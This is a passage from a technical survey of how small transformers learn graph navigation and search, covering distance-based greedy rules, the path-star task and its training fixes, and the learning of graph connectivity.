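A year earlier, in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) had found a similar rule based on nodes instead of edges. Their model learned the graph in its weights. The graph had 200 nodes and directed edges with no cycles, and the training data included every edge and some of the longer paths. The model then had to find paths between pairs of nodes it had not been trained on.

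To see how it did this, the researchers reduced the model to one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. The head attended almost entirely to the goal and the current node. They replaced the model with a rule that gives each possible next node x the score

e(x) · v(goal) + e(x) · v(current),

and picks the highest. Here e(x) is the token vector of x, and v is the vector that the head copies from the goal or the current node. On their account, the rule combines knowledge of which nodes follow the current one with a preference for nodes near the goal. The measurements support the second part: the product of v(goal) with a node's token vector tended to fall as that node's distance from the goal increased.

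The rule also explains why the model favored short paths, even though its training paths were picked at random from all possible paths. A node closer to the goal gets a higher score, so the model tends to take the more direct route without comparing the lengths of whole paths.

On 500 held-out pairs, the simplified rule was right 99.8 per cent of the time and the full model 99.6 per cent. The rule uses the model's own weights, so this is much more direct evidence than the score of Spectral Line Navigation, which computes its coordinates from the graph alone. But when Khona and colleagues compared the paths themselves on 2,000 pairs, only a little over 75 per cent were identical, so two procedures can be almost equally accurate and still choose different paths.

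That is a problem for the comparison in *Spectral Journey*, where the two scores differ by a tenth of a percentage point. At 99.32 per cent, the algorithm fails on about 3,400 of the 500,000 test queries. If the model tended to fail on the same queries, that would be strong evidence for a shared method, but Cohen and colleagues do not report whether it did. They did find that the model's failures were concentrated where the graph had other paths only slightly longer than the shortest one. Approximate distances would produce such errors, but so would other imprecise methods.

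A fixed graph also takes far less space to represent. The simplified model of Khona and colleagues generalised to all the held-out pairs once its vectors had about 20 dimensions, although a graph of the kind they used has roughly a thousand edges. Some fixed graphs are easier to represent this way than others. Roy and Saparov contrasted grids, where comparing two nodes' coordinates is enough to determine whether one can reach the other, with sets of separate chains, where coordinates that allow this are much harder to find.

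A greedy rule gives one move at a time, so the model benefits from it only if it writes the path out. Khona and colleagues also trained models to say whether a path exists between two nodes. Models that wrote out a path first were more accurate than those that answered immediately, and the gap was larger when the training data contained only short paths.

### A layout can be present and unused

Neither study changed the supposed coordinates inside the model to see whether its route changed. Work on large language models illustrates why that test matters. Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave models long random walks over a graph whose nodes were named with unrelated words. The arrangement of the models' vectors for those words gradually came to match the graph.

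*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can then use the layout. It calls a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but has no causal effect on the response. Four open-weight models could continue a random walk that appeared in their own reply, but had trouble naming a valid next node when the walk was in the user's message. The layout had formed equally well in both cases, so a test of distances alone would not have detected the difference.

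In a follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) asked models for the node two steps to the right on a grid. Accuracy rose when the prompt first worked through the same task on other grids with different node names, but a probe recovered the new grid equally well with or without those demonstrations. As a causal test of whether the models used the layout, the researchers erased the few dimensions that held it and, as a control, the same number of random dimensions. The gap between the two kinds of erasure was larger when the prompt included demonstrations, so the demonstrations made the models rely more on the layout without making it easier to decode.

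A similar test of the two-layer model could swap the vectors for edges 1-2 and 2-3 of the five-node chain after the first layer, keeping the node names as intact as possible. If the model compares distances, it should then move from 2 to 1, away from the goal. But the same vectors may also identify the edges, so a clean test would have to separate an edge's position from its name.

### Looking for a plan and finding a direction

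Fang and Rajan looked more directly for route planning in their tree-maze model and in a similar model for a five-by-five grid. These models learn where the reward is from the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

Standard reinforcement learning suggests two ways to choose a move. A model-free agent stores a value for each location or action, an estimate of the reward that will follow. A model-based agent uses its knowledge of the environment to work out a route from where it is. To test for the first, Fang and Rajan tried to decode values from the network's activations. They tested for the second in two ways:

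- **Integrated gradients.** This method starts from a blank input, changes it gradually into the real one and adds up how strongly each part affects the output along the way. If the model were planning a route from its current location to the goal, the records of the locations in between should receive a substantial share of the credit. They received little or none.
- **Attention masking.** The model chose just as well when it could not attend to those records.

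Fang and Rajan concluded that neither standard account described the model. In the grid, they could instead decode the model's horizontal and vertical position and the angle to the goal. In a grid without walls, those are enough to choose a good move without a list of intermediate locations.

The model's behaviour fits this explanation. When there was a direct route to the goal that the recorded exploration had not followed, the model took it in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent by chance. A model with coordinates can head towards a goal across ground it has no record of crossing, which would be hard for a model that could only repeat stretches of recorded path. However, decoding an angle doesn't prove that the angle determines the move.

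The tree-maze model did not have such a simple option, because the direction of the reward is a poor guide to which branch leads there. It apparently relied on the path it had marked while reading the record. The masking test could miss that earlier work, since the relevant tokens may already contain the joined path by then. The tests rule out only a plan assembled from the intermediate records after the model receives its current location.

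### Is navigating by distance search?

The greedy rule is hard to call internal search, even in the broad sense used here. Spectral Line Navigation compares the edges at the current node but not the routes that continue from them. It also can't detect that a promising edge leads the long way round, as in the ring, without better coordinates.

Computing the coordinates, however, may involve traversing the graph. One standard way to find eigenvectors is to multiply a list of values by a matrix repeatedly, and each multiplication mixes an edge's value with those of the edges it touches. A network that did this would pass information along the graph, which counts as traversal even though it happens before any route is chosen. But in the proposed account the coordinates are present after a single layer, which allows little repeated mixing, and nobody has identified the computation that produces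 them.

The rule is more capable than the dead-end and longest-branch rules because its moves depend on the goal. From node 3 of the chain, it moves to 4 if the goal is 5 and to 2 if the goal is 1. Changing the goal would therefore not reveal that a model uses this rule, but testing the model on graphs with misleading coordinates would, particularly if it made the same wrong turns as the algorithm.

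Relying on closeness in the embedding can still be a shortcut, because closeness doesn't establish that an edge leads to the goal. *Spectral Journey* could not test for this failure because every graph in its data was connected. Any edge at the current node was therefore connected to the goal, and training never penalised a model for failing to check.

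## Why does next-token training fail on a simple star-shaped graph?

Next-token training fails on a star-shaped graph because every node of the answer except one is easy to predict from a single edge, and the model learns very little about search from predicting the remaining node. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the task to expose this weakness in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* and blamed the easy predictions. Later experiments suggest that the easy predictions matter less than the lack of smaller versions of the same problem in the training data.

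### A graph with one hard choice

A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several separate chains leading out of it. The goal is the last node of one chain, and the model has to write out that chain from start to goal. Chain lengths here count nodes, including the start, so a graph with five chains of five nodes has 21 nodes and 20 edges.

Suppose the correct chain is S→A→B→C→G. The prompt lists all 20 edges in random order, then gives the start S and the goal G. In the real task the node names are random numbers, so the model can't identify A as the right first step by its name.

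Tracing the path backwards from G involves no choices, because only one edge leads into each node along the way. The edge into G comes from C, the edge into C comes from B, and so on back to S. Deduction heads perform these lookups in the tree model. Tracing the path forwards starts with a choice among five edges out of S, and nothing close to S distinguishes the one that leads to G.

The usual way to train a language model on such answers is teacher forcing. The model predicts each token after receiving the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. For this graph, that produces four predictions:

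| Correct nodes supplied | Node to predict | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| S | A | tracing back from G through C and B |
| S, A | B | the one edge out of A |
| S, A, B | C | the one edge out of B |
| S, A, B, C | G | the one edge out of C |

The last three rows need neither the goal nor any lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. If Q stands for the prompt, the training loss on this example is

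−log p(A | Q, S) − log p(B | Q, S, A) − log p(C | Q, S, A, B) − log p(G | Q, S, A, B, C).

A model that has learned to follow single edges brings the last three terms close to zero. If it guesses evenly among the five chains, the first term stays at log 5, or about 1.61. Such a model predicts an average of 80 per cent of the nodes correctly during training, but gets only one path in five right when it has to write the path unaided.

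On five chains of five nodes, a small GPT-style model trained from scratch got 19.1 per cent of paths right, a pretrained GPT-2 Large got 19.4 per cent, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, got 20.2 per cent. With two chains, all three scored between 48 and 50 per cent. In general, accuracy was about 1/d for d chains, the rate expected from choosing a chain at random. The models had fitted their 200,000 training graphs perfectly, and the test graphs had the same shape and size, so unfamiliar graphs don't explain the failure. The models went wrong at the first step, so small errors building up along the path don't explain it either.

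To confirm that the models were following single edges, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node. On graphs with up to ten chains, the models then followed that neighbour's chain to its end at least 95.9 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

### A failure to learn, not to represent

It isn't obvious why the first node is so hard to learn. Every training example still provides a signal for it, and the model can predict it reliably on new graphs only by solving the problem.

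Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is all or nothing. To find A, the model has to make three lookups in a row, from G to C, from C to B and from B to A. If any of them is wrong, the answer will almost always be wrong too, so the model gets no credit for getting two of the three right. If the model could try ten operations at each step, there would be 10³ = 1,000 combinations, and the loss wouldn't show which ones were nearly right. With k candidate operations and n steps, there are kⁿ combinations, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

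The argument assumes that the model has to discover each step separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a model inclined to repeat one operation at every step would have to search only ten possibilities instead of 1,000. Training can sometimes find a repeated operation, as shown by transformers that learn path merging on other graphs. The exponential count is therefore best read as an explanation of why learning is hard under some conditions, not as proof that it is impossible.

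In a further experiment, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, which removed the single-edge predictions. It still scored 18.9 per cent with five chains, so the shortcut doesn't actively interfere with learning the first node. The model uses the shortcut to predict the rest of the answer, which leaves only the first node to learn, and it couldn't learn that even as a separate task.

In the other experiment, the models wrote the path from the goal back to the start, and all three scored above 99 per cent on five chains. Evidently they can learn the backward lookup when each lookup has its own training target. But writing the path in reverse takes only one lookup per output, so this result doesn't show that a transformer could do all the lookups internally before writing A.

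*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) supplies that proof with programs written in RASP, a small programming language. RASP's operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, so a working program proves that some transformer can solve the task. Frydenlund wrote several programs for shuffled edges, including one for models with a causal mask. In the simpler programs, the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Another program merges paths, so its number of layers grows only logarithmically with that length, and it stores intermediate results at the markers between edges.

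The result therefore shows only that weights that solve the task exist and that standard training on star graphs of one fixed size didn't find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure occurs in more complex tasks, such as writing a story whose ending the author has to plan in advance, but they did not test this.

### Changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund first varied how the prompt presents the graph. When the edges of each chain stayed together and in order, and the start and goal came before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of chains from two to five. A model can solve this version without searching the graph, because the right first node is always a fixed number of positions before the goal in the edge list and can be found by counting. When the edges were shuffled, every run failed again.

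Overfitting was another possible cause. With 100 possible names for 21 nodes, there are more than 10⁴¹ combinations of graph and goal, so a training set of two million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. The model can then fit the answers using accidental features of each graph. Frydenlund added copies of each training graph with a different goal. This reduced the overfitting, but the causal model still did not learn the shuffled task.

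The copies did help some other designs. A model that read the graph without a causal mask but wrote the path with ordinary teacher forcing succeeded in 5 of 11 runs on three chains. This was the first sign that teacher forcing alone doesn't make the task unlearnable.

In 2025, Frydenlund got causal models to learn it too. These had eight layers and trained on 100 million graphs, generated during training so that the model could not overfit a fixed set. Ordinary training still failed in all five runs at every size, even with two chains of five nodes. Listing each chain's edges in order from the start was enough for every run to succeed with two, three or four chains of five nodes. The causal mask therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, because with shuffled edges the model needs one rule for when a chain's next edge comes later in the prompt and another for when it comes earlier.

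Several other changes worked when the edges were fully shuffled. The table gives the percentage of runs that got more than 95 per cent of paths right on graphs with five chains.

| Change to training | 5 nodes per chain | 7 nodes | 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Hide some of the correct earlier nodes | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank all upcoming nodes by their order | 80 | 60 | 60 |
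| Train mostly on branching graphs, test on stars | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Use any node on the chain as the goal | 40 | 40 | not run |
| Mix in shorter chains, in training and testing | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Frydenlund's explanation is that each change gives the model smaller versions of the full problem. If B is the goal instead of G, finding A takes one lookup instead of three. If training hides A, the model has to find B by tracing back from G, which takes the first two of the three lookups needed to find A. A model that has learned these smaller versions has most of what it needs to solve the full problem.

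Hiding earlier nodes blocks the single-edge shortcut part of the time. Varying the goal or the chain length leaves it intact, since every node after the first is still a one-edge lookup, yet those runs also succeeded. Bachmann and Nagarajan were right about where the training signal goes, but the shortcut doesn't have to be blocked for training to succeed. Frydenlund leaves open why the smaller problems are needed.

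In one experiment, the model had to write the first node of every chain next to the last node of the same chain before giving the path, with the pairs sorted by the name of the first node. It learned to list the first nodes in order, which it can do by finding the neighbours of S. But with four chains, it matched the first node on the list to the correct last node only a quarter of the time. This step involves no choice, because exactly one path leads from a given first node to the end of its chain. Only 4 of 80 runs of this kind learned the task. The hard part thus seems to be joining edges into a path, which makes the star graph a questionable test of planning.

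The results are also fragile. Varying the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs on chains of five nodes, but in only 3 of 20 under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed training set, 100 possible names and the goal after the graph. Hu and colleagues had earlier reported that the same change failed, but so few successes would be easy to miss. None of the methods scales well. Ranking the upcoming nodes did best, but none of its five runs on graphs with five chains of 12 nodes reached 95 per cent accuracy. All five runs were well above chance when training stopped, and might have reached that level with more training.

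### How predicting a later node helps with the first

Multi-token prediction is a related method that developers of large language models already use. The model gets extra output heads that predict the second or third token ahead from the same position. During generation it uses only the ordinary head and writes one token at a time, so any benefit has to come from how the extra targets change the weights during training.

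Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that training a model to predict one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent on two chains of five nodes, with 500,000 training examples. They then tried binary trees in which every node on the way to the goal has two children, so the model can never just follow the only outgoing edge. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Blocking the shortcut therefore can't be the whole explanation for its advantage here either.

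To find the rest of it, they analysed a simplified transformer with two layers, on two chains of three nodes. Take the edges S→A, A→G, S→B and B→C, with G as the goal. Written without separators, the prompt has ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | S | A | A | G | S | B | B | C | G | S |

The first eight are the edges, position 9 holds the goal and position 10 the start. The model has to predict A from position 10. Huang and colleagues describe a circuit that does this in two steps, which they call reverse reasoning:

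1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. Position 10 picks up the goal, G, from position 9. Position 4, where G appears as the end of an edge, picks up A from position 3.
2. In the second layer, position 10 looks for G among the edges, finds position 4 and copies what the first layer stored there, which is A.

Position 9 also holds G, but there the first layer has stored C, the last token of the edge list, so the second layer must also learn to avoid position 9. Otherwise, this is a deduction head climbing one edge, and the first layer does the same preparatory work as in the tree model.

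The circuit needs the first layer to look one position back, and next-token training pushes the other way. At the start of training, the attention weights are all zero and the second layer simply averages everything the first layer produces. The loss on A can then only teach the first layer to look where A tends to be. A appears somewhere among the edges but never at position 9, which always holds the goal, so from position 10 looking one back appears to be a mistake. Let w(k) be the first layer's preference for looking k positions back. Huang and colleagues calculated how raising each preference changes the average probability that the model gives to A:

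- for w(1), (1/10) × (1/648 − 1/100), or about −0.0008;
- for w(k) with k of 2 or more, (1/10) × (1/648 + 1/400), or about +0.0004.

Gradient descent therefore lowers w(1) and raises the others, which spreads attention over the edge list and moves the model away from the circuit.

The extra head is instead trained to predict, from position 10, the token after A, which is G. It reads the first layer's output directly, bypassing the untrained second layer. Because G is always at position 9, this loss raises w(1) from the first update. The task only requires copying the goal from the prompt, but it also helps the model read the edges because the attention preferences depend only on distance. A first layer that learns to attend one position back from position 10 also does so from position 4, where it reads A. Once every edge is joined in this way, the ordinary loss on A can teach the second layer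 to match the goal with the right edge.

The proof is neat, but it relies on several simplifications. The first layer is trained on the extra loss alone, then frozen while the second is trained. The proof also assumes that the extra head reads from the first layer and that attention in that layer depends only on distance. The argument wouldn't apply directly to five-node chains, because the token two ahead is B, whose place in a shuffled list varies, whereas in three-node chains it is always the goal.

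The idealised circuit doesn't write out the whole path either, because after it outputs A, it predicts A again instead of G. The loss on that second prediction is large, but its gradient is so small that training hardly corrects it. The theory explains how a model could learn the hard first choice, but not the easy step after it, which some other part of the network would have to handle.

To check a more realistic model, Huang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on a million graphs, each with five chains of five nodes. Next-token training gave 97 per cent accuracy on the training graphs and 20 per cent on new ones, while three-token prediction gave 100 per cent on both. They also averaged the attention patterns over 544 test graphs at the point where the model predicts the first node. The three-token model attended mostly to the goal,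 chiefly in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token model attended mostly to the start, particularly in layers 7 and 8.

This fits a search that begins at the goal, but any method that uses the goal has to attend to it at some point. The maps don't show the model going on to C and B, and the researchers didn't change any activations to test whether the answer changed with them. The accuracy figures are strong evidence that the extra targets help, but the evidence that the larger model uses a longer version of the two-layer circuit is much weaker.

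### Other ways to change the target

Multi-token prediction doesn't always succeed at this size. A 2025 comparison found that it failed on five chains of length five, where the eight-layer model was perfect. The outcome may depend on the amount of data, the size of the model or how many tokens it predicts. Huang and colleagues' results varied with the amount of data and model size, and Frydenlund's runs often ended differently when only the random seed changed.

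Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy was to remove teacher forcing. They replaced the correct earlier nodes with identical blank tokens and trained the model to predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.0 per cent of graphs with five chains of five nodes and 97.8 per cent of those with ten chains of five. It learned the nodes near the goal first, as we would expect if it were working backwards. But it scored zero on graphs with 20 chains of five nodes and on those with two chains of 20. The small GPT learned only the easiest case, two chains of five, and Mamba learned none. In most of these failures the models couldn't fit even the training graphs, because without the shortcut they had no easy way to make progress.

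Arbitrary-order masking is a compromise between the two. Training hides a random selection of the path's nodes, and the model fills them in from whatever remains visible on either side. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this on the path-star task, but Frydenlund found its description too brief for a comparison. Frydenlund's own version used a model with no causal mask and more layers than the first attempt. With the extra copies of each graph, it succeeded in all 11 runs on five chains of five nodes. Without the copies, only 2 of 11 runs succeeded. With the copies but every node hidden, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy, 7 of 11 succeeded.

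This method should allow an even simpler solution. A model that can fill in nodes in any order could write G first, then C, then B, with one lookup each. Frydenlund's models didn't learn that order. Once trained, they produced the whole path in a single pass as accurately as they did over several passes.

The ranking method in the table above belongs to the same family. At each step, it trains the model to rank the upcoming nodes in the order they occur, and all of them above the nodes on other chains. A simpler variant rewards every upcoming node equally. On graphs with five chains of five nodes, this variant succeeded in one of five runs and ranking succeeded in four, so the order seems to carry useful information.

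Other researchers have added components to the model. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) inserts extra tokens into the input and predicts later tokens from those positions. Frydenlund considers this closely related to masking, except that the extra tokens leave the correct nodes in place. *Semformer* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to compress the coming tokens into a short internal code, then trains the language model to predict that code before it writes anything. According to Frydenlund, a simple baseline that predicted the unordered set of nodes on the path did nearly as well and solved the task in most cases. So the compressed code may add little beyond giving the model a target that covers the whole path.

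Extra computation without such a target is less promising. Yin and colleagues also gave the model blank tokens to compute on, with nothing to predict at those positions, but this did not work. They used a fixed training set, so overfitting may have contributed to the failure.

### Models that learn from the next node alone

This seems to conflict with the path-merging experiments, where Saparov and colleagues' models learned star-shaped graphs even though they were trained only to predict the next node. Bachmann and Nagarajan's model had the same kind of target when it was trained only on the first node, but it never did better than chance.

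The path-merging models had the same target as those in the original path-star experiments, but most other parts of the setup differed. Frydenlund points out that the path-merging models had no causal mask on star graphs, trained on far more examples, and used a different optimiser and a different way of combining names with positions. Their training graphs also varied in lookahead, which supplied the smaller problems, whereas each model in the original experiments trained only on graphs that were equally hard.

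No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so their relative importance is unknown. Frydenlund's runs with mixed chain lengths come closest to such a test. They kept the causal mask and ordinary teacher forcing, and varying the chain length was enough to make small star graphs learnable.

The same reasoning probably explains why Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model learned backward chaining from ordinary next-token training, since the paths in its trees could fork close to the goal as well as far from it. A path-star graph forks only at the start, as far from the goal as possible.

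## What makes training settle on a general algorithm or on a shortcut?

When a transformer learns which nodes of a graph are connected, training tends to settle on a general algorithm if the model has enough layers to solve nearly all the training graphs. If it has too few layers for too many of the graphs, training also strengthens a shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues showed this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, partly by proof and partly by experiment. Work on grids suggests that the kind of path in the training examples also matters. A model trained on random wandering built a better map than models trained on shortest paths.

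### Right on random graphs, wrong on two cliques

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random undirected graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8 per cent chance of sharing an edge. For every pair of nodes, the model had to output whether a path connects them. It trained on a billion graphs, each used only once. More than 10⁵⁷ labelled graphs of this size exist, so the model could not memorise them all.

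The model was almost perfect on new random graphs, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on two separate chains of ten nodes and on two separate cliques of ten nodes (in a clique, every node has an edge to every other). Neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers fixed this.

A graph counts as correct only if all 400 entries of the answer are correct, so a model that got 1 per cent of the entries wrong on every graph would score zero. Even with such strict scoring, the result on cliques is remarkable. Any two connected nodes in a clique already share an edge, so the model could have scored 100 per cent by copying its input to its output.

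### Connectivity from powers of a matrix

The model receives the graph as an adjacency matrix, A, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and 1s along the diagonal. Suppose a graph has the chain 1-2-3 and a separate node 4. Its matrix is

| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and multiplying it by itself gives

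| A² | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry of A² counts the two-step walks between two nodes, where staying put counts as a step. The entry for nodes 1 and 3 rises from 0 in A to 1 in A² because of the walk 1→2→3. The entries for node 4 and the other nodes stay at 0 no matter how many times we multiply by A.

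This gives an exact algorithm for connectivity, which raises A to a high enough power and marks every entry above zero. The power has to be at least the graph's diameter, the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes. In this example, the diameter is 2.

### Why each layer triples the reach

For the proofs, Ye and colleagues used a simplified model called a disentangled transformer. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it in, which makes it easier to trace where information came from. The result of one layer is

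(1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h,

where n is the number of nodes, h has one row per node, W is the matrix the layer learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the start, h contains the identity matrix and A side by side.

Suppose W is the identity matrix. The product h hᵀ then gives two nodes a positive score if their rows have an entry in common, and the final multiplication by h copies information between those nodes. If the rows already contain A^m, the layer produces A^m · A^m · A^m = A^(3m).

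On a chain of ten nodes, the row for node 1 initially covers nodes 1 and 2, and the row for node 3 covers nodes 2 to 4. They overlap at node 2, so node 1 copies from node 3 and reaches node 4, three steps away. In the next layer, node 1 covers nodes 1 to 4 and node 7 covers nodes 4 to 10. They overlap at node 4, so node 1 reaches the far end of the chain, nine steps away. Here one node can copy from another if both have reached some node in common, whereas path merging only doubles the reach because a node copies from another node it has already reached.

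With L layers, the model can therefore solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. Ye and colleagues also proved that it can do no better if W has no negative entries. For any such weights, there is a graph of diameter 3^L + 1 that the model gets wrong. The proof considers two cases:

- Some layer gives a positive score to two nodes with no path between them. Later layers cannot subtract anything, so the error survives to the output.
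- No layer ever does this. Information then stays within each connected part of the graph, and its reach can grow at most threefold per layer.

Trained models reached the same limit. A two-layer model on 24-node graphs was at least 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and a three-layer model on 64-node graphs was equally accurate up to 27 steps. Both were unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps. The researchers did not force the weights to stay non-negative in these experiments, so the limit seems to apply beyond the case covered by the proof.

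The longest distance a model with L layers can handle, 3^L steps, is called its capacity. This makes the failure on chains more puzzling, because the ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, which is exactly the capacity of a two-layer model.

### Following edges or counting them

The explanation begins with a symmetry. Renaming the nodes of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected, so a layer has no reason to treat node 3 differently from node 7. If the weights respect this, each n × n block of W can have only two distinct values, one along the diagonal and one everywhere else. The block then has the form

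pI + qJ,

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of 1s, and p and q are numbers that the model learns. Models that Ye and colleagues trained from random weights, without imposing this form, converged to something close to it.

The two terms do very different things. In the block that compares the nodes' rows of A, the score for nodes i and k is

p · (A²)ᵢₖ + q · dᵢ · dₖ,

where dᵢ is the sum of row i, which is the node's number of edges plus one. The p term counts two-step walks, so it follows the graph. The q term multiplies the two nodes' degrees and ignores which nodes their edges lead to. For the four-node graph, the terms give:

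| Pair | Connected? | Two-step walks | Product of row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | no | 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | no | 0 | 2 |

The degree term is a shortcut that often works on random graphs. These graphs tend to have one large connected part and some fragments, and a node with many edges is probably in the large part. Two such nodes are therefore probably connected.

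The shortcut fails completely on two separate cliques of ten nodes, because every row sums to 10 and the product is 100 for any pair, whether or not the nodes are in the same clique. On two chains, the product is 9 for any two nodes that aren't at an end, even if they are in different chains.

The trained models used both terms at once. A model that fails on two cliques may still follow edges for most of its answers, with the degree term adding false connections.

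### Which graphs strengthen the shortcut

Ye and colleagues next worked out how training changes q. Let φ be the probability that the model currently gives to a pair being connected, and let D be the amount by which the pair's score rises as q rises. The slope of the loss with respect to q is then proportional to the average over training graphs of

Σ D (unconnected pairs) − Σ D · (1 − φ)/φ (connected pairs).

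If this is positive, training lowers q. Unconnected pairs always push q down, because the degree term gives them a score they should not have. Connected pairs push q up, but only weakly if the model can already tell that they are connected. At φ = 0.99, a connected pair contributes only about 0.01 of its D. At φ = 0.1, it contributes nine times its D, enough to outweigh eight unconnected pairs with the same D.

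Capacity determines whether a pair of nodes keeps supporting the shortcut. If the two nodes are within 3^L steps of each other, the p term can learn to connect them, φ approaches 1, and the pair stops supporting the shortcut. If they are further apart, the p term cannot connect them. Only raising q can then reduce the loss on that pair, so the pair keeps pushing q up throughout training.

In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, the degree term and the edge-following term both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, while most connected pairs still had low probabilities. The degree term then shrank, though not to zero, and the edge-following term became dominant.

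This process needs disconnected graphs, because only they contain pairs that lower q. If every training graph were connected, "yes" would always be the right answer and training would never penalize the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues derived a similar balance for their looped model, in which the shortcut is an even guess across all pairs instead of a degree count. At the training depth, the part of the output that depends on the graph ends up with a weight of

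κ / (κ + δ),

where κ is the average number of separate components beyond the first, and δ is the average squared error that remains after the model has spread information as far as it can. If κ is 3 and δ is 1, the graph gets a weight of 0.75 and the even guess gets 0.25. More disconnected graphs weaken the guess and more unresolved graphs strengthen it, as in the analysis by Ye and colleagues.

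This version has no sharp threshold, though, because the looped model has to spread its values evenly across each component, which takes longer than reaching every node. Some error, and so some guessing, can remain even when every training graph has a diameter within 3^L.

### Keeping the training graphs within reach

If graphs beyond the model's capacity cause the problem, removing them should help. Ye and colleagues repeated the one-layer experiment using only graphs with a diameter of at most 3. The edge-following term's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100 per cent, and the degree term no longer grew.

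The remedy also worked on the standard two-layer transformer that had failed at the start. The researchers trained it on the same kind of 20-node random graphs but left out any with a diameter above 9. It then generalised to two separate chains and did better on two cliques. Since the architecture and the task were the same, this is strong evidence that the unsolvable graphs had caused the failure.

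The filtering doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers mixed some graphs beyond capacity back in, the simplified model still got every pair of chains right as long as the edge-following term accounted for more than about 90 per cent of the squared weights.

Removing too many hard graphs is also harmful. For the one-layer model, with its capacity of 3, Ye and colleagues compared three limits on the training graphs:

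| Largest diameter in training | Result on pairs of separate chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | works on chains of length 2, fails at length 3 |
| 3 | works on both lengths |
| 4 | struggles on both lengths |

The training data must include some graphs exactly at the model's capacity, or the model learns a procedure that stops before reaching that capacity. The theorems don't predict this. They give conditions under which q falls to zero, but p could also be zero, and the model would then recognise only the connections already in its input. Ye and colleagues state that a model without the degree term reaches its full capacity, but the lemma they rely on only sets an upper limit on its reach.

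Other models also learn to search only as far as their training requires. Saparov and colleagues' path-merging models did so, although they had enough layers to search further. The depth-2 trees in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* matter for a similar reason. When the model trains only on trees of depth 1, its success rate falls exponentially as the trees get deeper.

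The right adjustment therefore depends on the training graphs. Saparov and colleagues had to make their random graphs harder, while the fix in the connectivity experiments was to leave out the hardest graphs.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs about training assume that the weights are non-negative and already have the form pI + qJ. They also assume a particular loss function and, more importantly, that the push from unconnected pairs outweighs the push from connected ones. Ye and colleagues don't derive this last condition from the diameters alone. They found experimentally that limiting the diameter is enough in practice.

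The task is also much simpler than finding a route. The adjacency matrix lists all of each node's neighbours in one row, so the model doesn't have to assemble edges from a shuffled list, which Frydenlund found to be a large part of the difficulty on star-shaped graphs. The model only has to report whether a path exists, without choosing between branches or comparing the lengths of two routes.

When the graph is given as a list of edges, a transformer with enough layers for the task can evidently still fail to learn it. Eight layers of path merging could in principle reach 128 steps, far more than the path-merging and path-star experiments required, but many of the eight-layer models in those experiments failed to learn.

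Diameter is a poor measure of difficulty when the model learns a single graph in its weights. Roy and Saparov's models learned a 100-node grid more easily than ten separate chains, even though paths had up to 18 edges in the grid and only nine in the chains. This was probably because the models could compare coordinates in the grid instead of tracing a path. Grids with more dimensions were harder to learn, as were sets with more chains.

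### Wandering and planning on a grid

The other explanation concerns what the training examples show. The GPT-2 models that Baumgartner and colleagues trained on four-by-four grids came in three versions, each with 124 million parameters and a million training examples:

- The random-walk model read walks of 120 steps and learned to predict the next direction and cell.
- The shortest-path model read a walk that visited all 16 cells exactly once, then had to output a shortest path between two of them.
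- The hybrid began as a copy of the shortest-path model. The researchers then trained it further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the description of the grid.

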